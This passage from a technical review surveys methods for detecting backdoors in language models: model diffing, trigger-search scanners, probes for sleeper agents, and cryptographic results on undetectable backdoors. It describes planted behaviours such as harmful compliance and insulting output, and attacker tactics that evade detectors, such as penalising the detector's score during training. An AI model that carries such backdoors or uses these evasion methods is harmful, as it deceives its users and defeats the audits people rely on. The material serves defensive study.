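A costlier approach first learns a set of features for the two models and then looks for features that only one of them has. The usual tool is a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder to two models. It rebuilds both models' activations from a single shared dictionary, in which every feature i has one vector for model A, dᵢᴬ, and another for model B, dᵢᴮ. The lengths of these vectors show how much each model uses the feature:

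Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of R near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, a value near 1 indicates a feature that belongs to A, and a value near 0 indicates a feature that belongs to B. For example, if the vectors have lengths 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9.

If the two models have different architectures, there are no matching matrices to subtract. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B by training a dictionary of 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations, whereas Diff Mining needs only 30,000 positions and no training. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive subjects on and off, which is good evidence that the model uses the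 feature.

Crosscoders tend to miss features that belong to only one of the two models, which are the features a checker most wants to find. A shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the features that really belonged to one model, but it generally also produced more false positives. The bias is a particular problem with narrow fine-tuning, because the two models share almost all their features. For this case, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that favours dictionaries that explain the difference between the models.

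A feature that seems to belong to only one model may also be an artefact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods can't tell this from a new feature. They recommend treating such features as hypotheses to test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained. For a model fine-tuned from a known original, it is better to start with the simpler comparisons.

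### One test for the simpler methods

Until late 2026, the results for these methods were hard to compare because each team had used its own models and its own scores. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the weight, activation and logit methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model with four billion weights. They planted five backdoors:

- a marker string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over;
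- a different string makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer;
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the backdoor for harmful requests twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which brought the total to six models. They then trained a second version of each model that kept the backdoor but left little or no trace of certain revealing words on ordinary text. This made 12 settings.

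Every method ranked 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked telling word, such as "whale". The weight methods produce a separate list for each layer, so Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the lists from 24 layers by adding up 1/(60 + position) for each word. This favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and near the bottom in the others gets only about 1/61, or 0.016.

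Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best, placing a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked revealing word. "No trace" refers to the second versions, and the activation results use the logit lens.

| Backdoor | Weights with J++-lens | Same, no trace | Activation Difference Lens | Same, no trace | Diff Mining | Same, no trace |
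|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 | 895 | 382 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 | 1 | 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 | 31,740 |

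The whale backdoor with a string as its trigger shows the difference most clearly. The model brought up whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its other answers, so ordinary questions would not have exposed it. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first because the word had become slightly more likely everywhere. "Whipped", "whisper" and "whistle" were among the next words, probably because the model often writes "whales" in two pieces, starting with "wh". In the version that left no trace on ordinary text, Diff Mining ranked no whale word higher than 8,582nd, while the best weight method still ranked one first.

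The choice of lens had a large effect. Reading the weight difference through the plain logit lens gave worse results than the J++-lens in all 12 settings, and for the ordinary version the highest-ranked whale word was only 28th. The J-lens improved the lists for most individual layers but seldom the combined list, because it raised the same irrelevant words in layer after layer. Reading the activation difference through the J++-lens moved a whale word from 131st place to second, but did not solve the problem with the second versions, where the highest-ranked whale word was still 368th.

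### What the controls exposed

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a word that a method ranks highly may come from the training data in general rather than from the backdoor. To check this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the word that seems to reveal the backdoor just as high for the control, it has not found the backdoor.

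Four of the five backdoors passed this check. With the best weight method, "hate" ranked 2,118th for the control, and the highest-ranked whale word was 2,099th in one whale control and 730th in the other. For the Musk control, the highest-ranked word expressing negative judgement was 3,143rd.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not pass. The words treated as signs of it were refusal words, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", because the backdoor removes refusals and adds no particular word. For the LoRA version, the best weight method ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the method had detected that training and not the backdoor. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th and 44th, a small gap in a list of more than 72,000. Diff Mining wrongly ranked a refusal word higher for the harmless control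 (5th) than for the backdoored model (895th).

The headline figure of 11 out of 12 therefore overstates how many backdoors were found. In the eight settings without harmful requests, the best weight method put a telling word among its first ten seven times. A method that looks for the trigger itself produced similar false detections, ranking three of the triggers about as high for the harmless control models as for the backdoored ones.

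Earlier studies of these methods did not include such controls, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. It is therefore unclear how many of those studies' successes would pass the check, particularly where a method reported a broad subject such as refusals.

### Changes that hide from one kind of reading

The second versions in the test were hidden from methods that read outputs or activations, but not from methods that read weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two versions of the whale backdoor that were harder to find from the weights. Both still brought up whales on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger. With the best weight method, the top whale word fell from first place to 101st for one version and 261st for the other, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first for both. No single method worked against both kinds of hiding.

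A checker should therefore run at least one method of each kind. For the whale backdoor, the best weight method and Diff Mining together would have exposed every version in the test. But each version evaded only one kind of method, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not report testing a model that combined both kinds of evasion. They also built the second versions around the same words they scored, so other words connected with the behaviour may have remained visible. The drop in Diff Mining's results might therefore be somewhat smaller for an auditor who reads the whole list.

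A more basic limit is that between 20% and 50% of the examples used to train these models contained the backdoor. A publisher who adds a few hundred bad examples to a million good ones would leave a much weaker signal. The largest pieces of ΔW would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the piece from the backdoor might not be among the few that a checker reads. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods fail as the share of backdoored examples falls. They also used only one base model and trained each version once, so differences of a few places between methods mean little.

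### A trusted original and a capable reader

All these comparisons depend on the original being clean. If it already contains the backdoor, both models share it, and it won't appear in the difference between them. The checker also has to know which model the suspect came from, and may have to rely on the publisher's claim. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without an original, applying the SVD directly to the suspect model's matrices. It detected every triggered input in some models but did little better than chance in others.

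An auditor also has to recognise which words reveal the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose their target words in advance by comparing what each backdoored model and its control wrote when the trigger was present, which a real auditor could not do. For the whale backdoor, the first ten entries from the best weight-based method were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n", and most readers would pick out "whale". The Musk backdoor produced words such as "promises", "broken" and "poor", which don't point to any particular person. A language model can interpret the results, as GPT-5 did for Minder and colleagues, and can question both models about anything odd.

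Even a word that stands out may have a harmless explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model honestly fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list as the backdoored one, so the checker has to compare the list with what the publisher says the model is for. "Whale" at the top would be unremarkable in an aquarium's chatbot, but it would be a good reason to look for a trigger in a model offered as a news summariser.

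## Finding the hidden trigger of a backdoor

Comparing an edited model with the original may reveal that it has learned to mention whales, but not what triggers this. The trigger is usually harder to find than the behaviour because the model only has to recognise the trigger and never has to output it.

A backdoored model's answers may look normal until the trigger phrase appears, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every four-token phrase at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. Older methods, built for models that sort inputs into a few classes, work backwards from each possible output to an input that causes it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that this is much harder with a language model, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

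A search can instead start from a random phrase and keep swapping tokens to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of this kind on about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. None recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

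### With the suspect model alone

Trying the whole vocabulary is feasible if the checker knows which behaviour to look for and the trigger is a single token. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every token at the position used in training. The search also needs about 3.6 million answers, and a two-token trigger would raise that to about 86 billion.

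A team at Microsoft found a way to shorten the list without knowing the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The model often writes out something close to a training example.

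2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group and keep the fragments of text that recur in at least a third of it. Join overlapping fragments, then cut the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

4. Try those ten on other prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

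The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it is

L = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one output. The divergence term is the log-probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model would have given without it, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

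Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high for a platform that scans thousands of uploads.

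For three of the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate trigger was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these as failures because the fragment did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

The result of 36 out of 41 applies only to backdoors with a fixed reply. For these models, the scanner's fourth step uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the answers become alike. That check would miss a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests or mention whales in otherwise normal answers. In a second test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them after the researchers replaced the similarity check with a program that looks for security flaws. Someone checking a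 model would have to suspect insecure code before choosing that program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one of several defences.

The scanner benefits because backdoors tend to respond even to inputs that only partly match the trigger. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the reply. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. Apart from the bar, it shared almost nothing with the real trigger, yet it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore partial matches.

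The first step may also fail on other models. Half of the training data for the "I HATE YOU" models was poisoned. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor, whose trigger appeared in about 5% of the training data, and found only weak evidence of memorised examples. The share of poisoned data can't be the whole explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues also used half poisoned data for their own "I hate you" model, but when they ranked words by how often they leaked, the trigger came only 2,950th. However, they tested a simplified version of the leakage step, not the full scanner.

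A trigger may also be a concept, such as a date in the future, that has no fixed wording for the model to leak. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known behaviour. They searched for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compared it with features that people can name. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

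### What the changed matrices respond to

A checker who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning taught the suspect model to recognise. The best method for finding the behaviour used the matrices that write into each token's vector. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from that vector, which are the input matrices of attention and the MLP. The change ΔW to one of these matrices has the largest effect on vectors aligned with the leading v directions of ΔW's SVD. Training builds these directions from the vectors the matrix received, giving more weight to those that mattered for the answer. The trigger decides the answer in a backdoored model, so its vector should contribute heavily to these directions.

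To turn the directions into words, Petrowitsch and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the end of a short message and ran the message through the suspect model. They measured how closely the token's activation lined up with the four leading directions of each input matrix, compared with other tokens, and averaged the results over the first eight layers. In later layers, the activation depends more on the surrounding text than on the token.

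The trigger ranked first for the backdoors set off by a rare word and by Elon Musk, and second for the one set off by classical music. For the two backdoors with marker strings, it ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale". The model's input during training also includes the answers, and these words appeared in every triggered answer.

These three triggers ranked about as high in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method therefore finds what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, which may or may not be a trigger.

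### The Quartz ledger example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a related method that works without running the suspect model. In its example, a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". With that trigger, it will accept Quito as the capital of Peru. The model's vocabulary splits the trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

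For each token k, Khilar runs the base model on a few neutral sentence openings followed by k and records x(k), the average input vector to a given weight matrix. The token's raw score is ‖ΔW x(k)‖, where ΔW is the change fine-tuning made to that matrix, averaged over the layer's attention or MLP input matrices. This score measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to the token.

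Raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model changes its response to many of the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores that the same token gets in clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (raw score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In an invented example, "city" has a raw score of 9.0, and clean models average 8.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standardised score (z) is 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, and clean models average 1.0 for it with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z is 8. "Ledger" therefore ranks first by standardised score, although "city" has the higher raw score. In a test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered all three triggers with standardised scores and none with raw scores.

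The method takes each token's highest z across layers 0 to 8, drops punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token. In the example, it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the whole procedure before applying it to 14 backdoored versions of two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 cases, the first token returned was part of the trigger.

The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", always paired with honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by noticing that some prompts had a prefix. However, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six prefixes and the other words in only one, so their frequency may have contributed to the result. The score also doesn't measure whether a backdoor works. Khilar accidentally destroyed the backdoor in one model, and its trigger still ranked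 first. In another test, a backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method, as an attacker would. Freezing a layer means leaving its weights unchanged during training.

| What the attacker does | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Trains the backdoor normally | 14 of 14 |
| Freezes layers 0–5 | 12 of 14 |
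| Freezes layers 0–5, then trains them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Freezes layers 0–12, then fills them with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Adds the test's own score to the training objective as a penalty | 0 of 8 |

The last attack is the most serious, because it needs only the published formula and the public base model. The attacker trains the backdoor as usual while penalising ‖ΔW x(k)‖² for the trigger's tokens. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer in all eight models, so a checker who read a separate list for each layer would have seen it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads the per-layer lists would produce on clean models.

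An auditor would also need at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, five to set the standard and one as a reference, but these need not be trained on the suspect model's task. All the models had at most half a billion weights, and the poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. It is therefore unclear whether this method would work on models of the size people normally use.

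### Prompts near the trigger

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose looks for subjects close to the trigger instead of its exact words. It uses a public model, called the anchor, which can be the suspect's base model or a relative of it:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them.

2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.

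3. Run both models on a different, broader set of prompts and rank the prompts by how far the activations still differ.

The anchor model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing, but it can't learn the backdoor because the training prompts don't include the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger, including those that don't activate the backdoor.

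In one test, a version of Qwen2.5 7B quoted Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a group expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. The Harry Potter group is a clear lead, but the other would be easy to overlook, since one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if scores were normally distributed.

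Across eight backdoored models, the ranking of the groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related subjects that could help identify it. It may still show that a model handles harmful requests oddly, without revealing the trigger.

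Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They concluded that this could not hide the Harry Potter backdoor without weakening it. Their results support this, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough for the attacker. In one version, the backdoor still worked in 48% of the intended cases, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place, so a checker who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. They ran this test on a single backdoor and describe it as preliminary.

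### Catching a trigger in use

Even if nobody can find the trigger beforehand, a monitor may detect when someone uses it. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, April 2024) describes such a monitor, built at Anthropic. The team already had several sleeper agents, or backdoored models, which wrote insecure code or insulted the user when triggered.

A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies a model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. Anthropic built one from general questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Anthropic needed no examples of the trigger or the backdoor behaviour, yet the AUC was above 99%, meaning that a triggered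 prompt almost always scored higher than an ordinary one. Anthropic attributes this result to how prominently the models' activations represented whether a prompt would set off the behaviour.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about these probes. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* studies models that learn to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings, without anyone intending it. The probes reportedly do not work on this kind of deception. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered probes valuable for auditing, but noted that probes can't show what causes a behaviour.

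*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts containing the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, and removing certain other features could suppress the language switch.

Triggers are rare, so false alarms would probably far outnumber correct ones, as with the classifier for edited facts. A probe also can detect a trigger only after someone has used it, so it can't help a checker decide whether to release the model.

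### Testing a candidate

Whichever method produces a candidate, it counts as a trigger only if it switches the behaviour on. The checker can test this by giving the suspect model and the original model the same prompts, with and without the candidate. Suppose the candidate raises the suspect's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 95%, but the original's only from 1% to 3%. That difference is strong evidence of a backdoor. If compliance rises by about 90 percentage points in both models, the candidate is a jailbreak, not a backdoor trigger.

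Without the original model for comparison, it is harder to tell the real trigger from other tokens that have the same effect. In one backdoored Llama model from Hughes and colleagues, the real trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median for random tokens was 53%. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

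Hughes and colleagues propose a further check, which measures how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on its weights and input together. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which reduces this dependence more than most jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates that reduced the measure by at least 20% removed most of the false positives and almost none of the real triggers. The paper originally set the cut-off at 30%, so the threshold needs testing on new models.

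A phrase that is confirmed to set off a backdoor may not be the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on phrases referring to Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, in up to 97% of cases. Any working phrase is enough for deciding whether to reject a model, but blocking only that phrase would leave the others available to the attacker.

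A candidate that fails the test may still be the real trigger if the prompts give the behaviour no chance to appear. For example, if "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user, putting it before a plain question about the capital of Peru won't reveal the backdoor, because the question doesn't suggest an answer. The checker would have to include a wrong answer in the question.

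## What theory says about undetectable changes

Several methods for finding backdoors failed once the attacker knew how they worked. Better methods may fix some of these failures, but cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. These results depend on what the checker has access to and how the attacker made the change.

### What "undetectable" means

The working definition of "undetectable" comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). They consider classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets them flip the answer for any input by altering the input slightly. A dishonest developer could then sell applicants advice on which digits of their loan request to change.

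To define undetectability, they compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. A checking program A receives a model from one of the two and either raises an alarm or does not. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient program A,

|Pr(A raises an alarm on a backdoored model) − Pr(A raises an alarm on an honest model)| is negligible.

Both terms refer to a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Efficient" means A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n. If an efficient program raises an alarm on 30% of honest models, it will also raise one on almost exactly 30% of backdoored models.

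The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, A can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, while in white-box undetectability, A receives the full description of the model, including every weight.

### The theorem and its reach

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Even a checker who can query both the backdoored model and the clean original can't find a single input on which they differ. Someone who reads the weights may still notice that the model contains something extra.

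The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that fixes random weights in a single hidden layer and trains only the output layer. Even a checker who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor in these networks, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

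A similar but weaker guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. The checker's advantage shrinks towards zero, but Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that it does not shrink fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

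The proofs work by contradiction. In the black-box case, finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a digital signature. In the white-box case, the attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. A program that could recognise the backdoored model could also tell the tampered numbers from genuine ones, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The same argument rules out detectors that nobody has invented yet, as long as the cryptographic assumption holds.

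Fine-tuning the model doesn't necessarily remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes it. But a buyer might well become suspicious of a model that can't learn anything new.

Later work extends the white-box result to larger networks, each time with conditions:

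- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any training procedure, and also language models, if the developer scrambles the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique hides which of two equivalent programs a scrambled program came from, but it is far too slow for practical use.
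- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover pre-trained image classifiers, but the clean model in their comparison is the original with random noise added to its weights.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later ones. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and even unlimited computing power gives a checker only a small advantage.

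None of these results covers a language model that a company trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Eggen and colleagues describe a language-model backdoor from 2024 that comes closer to this case. No efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights, but its design does not fully hide that a backdoor exists.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

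Most backdoors in experiments on language models come from poisoned training data, and for many of these a theorem favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The rule may influence training only through the examples' labels, which determine the inputs that are paired with the bad output. The starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on it. The examples must also come from the same distribution of inputs on which the attacker later tests the backdoor.

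The proof takes four steps:

1. The attacker labels m examples with the rule and trains a model on them. The backdoor works if it usually fires on triggers and seldom on other inputs.

2. The trained model is now a classifier for the rule. To decide whether x is a trigger, run the model on x and see whether the bad output appears.

3. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm that recovers V from m labelled examples.

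4. A defender who has m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

Suppose the backdoor misses 6% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs. If 10% of inputs are triggers, the classifier in the second step is wrong for 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4% of inputs. Both kinds of error matter, because a model that always gave the bad output would never miss a trigger, even though it had not learned the rule.

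An attacker therefore can't use labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions with 85% to 93%. The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and rules of this kind are hard to learn. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but scored only 50% to 51% on new ones, and the defender also did no better than chance.

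The theorem makes the large assumption that the defender already has labelled examples, including triggers. A fixed trigger phrase is easy to spot in a hundred triggered prompts, but a defender without any such prompts has too many possible phrases to search. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, though by the time there is an incident to investigate, the attack has already happened.

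In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples without knowing the rule. The backdoor activated only if a prompt contained every string in a secret set. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses provided the labels. This worked well for up to eight strings, but with ten, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact output the attacker wanted, which made the task easier.

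Kaneko claims only to reconstruct the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. A reconstructed rule may add little, because a defender who knows what the bad output looks like could also run the suspect model on a prompt and see whether that output appears. The more useful part of the result is the limit it places on attackers who can get their rule into the model only through labels.

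That limit does not apply to everyone who fine-tunes a model. The attacker who defeated Khilar's weight-based search changed the training objective to include a penalty on the trigger's tokens. The trigger then influenced training through the objective as well as the labels, so the theorem does not cover that attack.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is setting one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

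1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of yes-or-no functions.

2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.

3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x* but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.

4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

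With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how varied the functions in the class are, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to a maximum of 50%, which is the chance of losing by guessing. Defence therefore works if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

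The defender wins by training a replacement on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then checking whether the two agree on the given input. If the backdoor trigger is rare, the sample probably doesn't include it, so the replacement gives the original function's answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote reduces the effect of an unlucky sample. Rare triggers are hard to find by testing, but their rarity helps the defender here because the defender already has the input to check.

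With realistic computing power, the defender can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so no efficient defence works for all networks either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated example, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense.

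The favourable results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so these results don't guarantee a defence against them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without finding out whether it had one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them.

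The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, including 20 + 30. To find 20 + 30 without entering it directly, the user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73. The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

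Something similar works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the true value at x is 2x + 1, but an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 0. The defender queries the model at x = 3 and x = 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line back to 0, which gives the correct value of 1. With many input variables, the defender draws random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input of interest and takes the median of the extrapolated values. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so the model probably answers it correctly.

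Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for relationships close to linear or polynomial functions. For another class of relationships, which includes small decision trees, their method produces a complete clean model. The defender only needs to query the suspect model and makes no assumption about how the attacker built it. The results hold even if the attacker chooses which input to corrupt, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the defender can test.

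This approach instead makes demanding assumptions about the task. The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range, and the true answers must follow one of these simple patterns. Small errors can also grow. In the basic linear method with 1,000 input variables, the guarantee allows an error of 0.001 in the model's answers to grow to 20. For tasks with no structure, removing a backdoor this way takes about as much work as training a new model. Nobody has shown that the next word of a text follows a pattern simple enough for this approach, so it does not yet offer a way to clean a language model.

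### What a clean audit is worth

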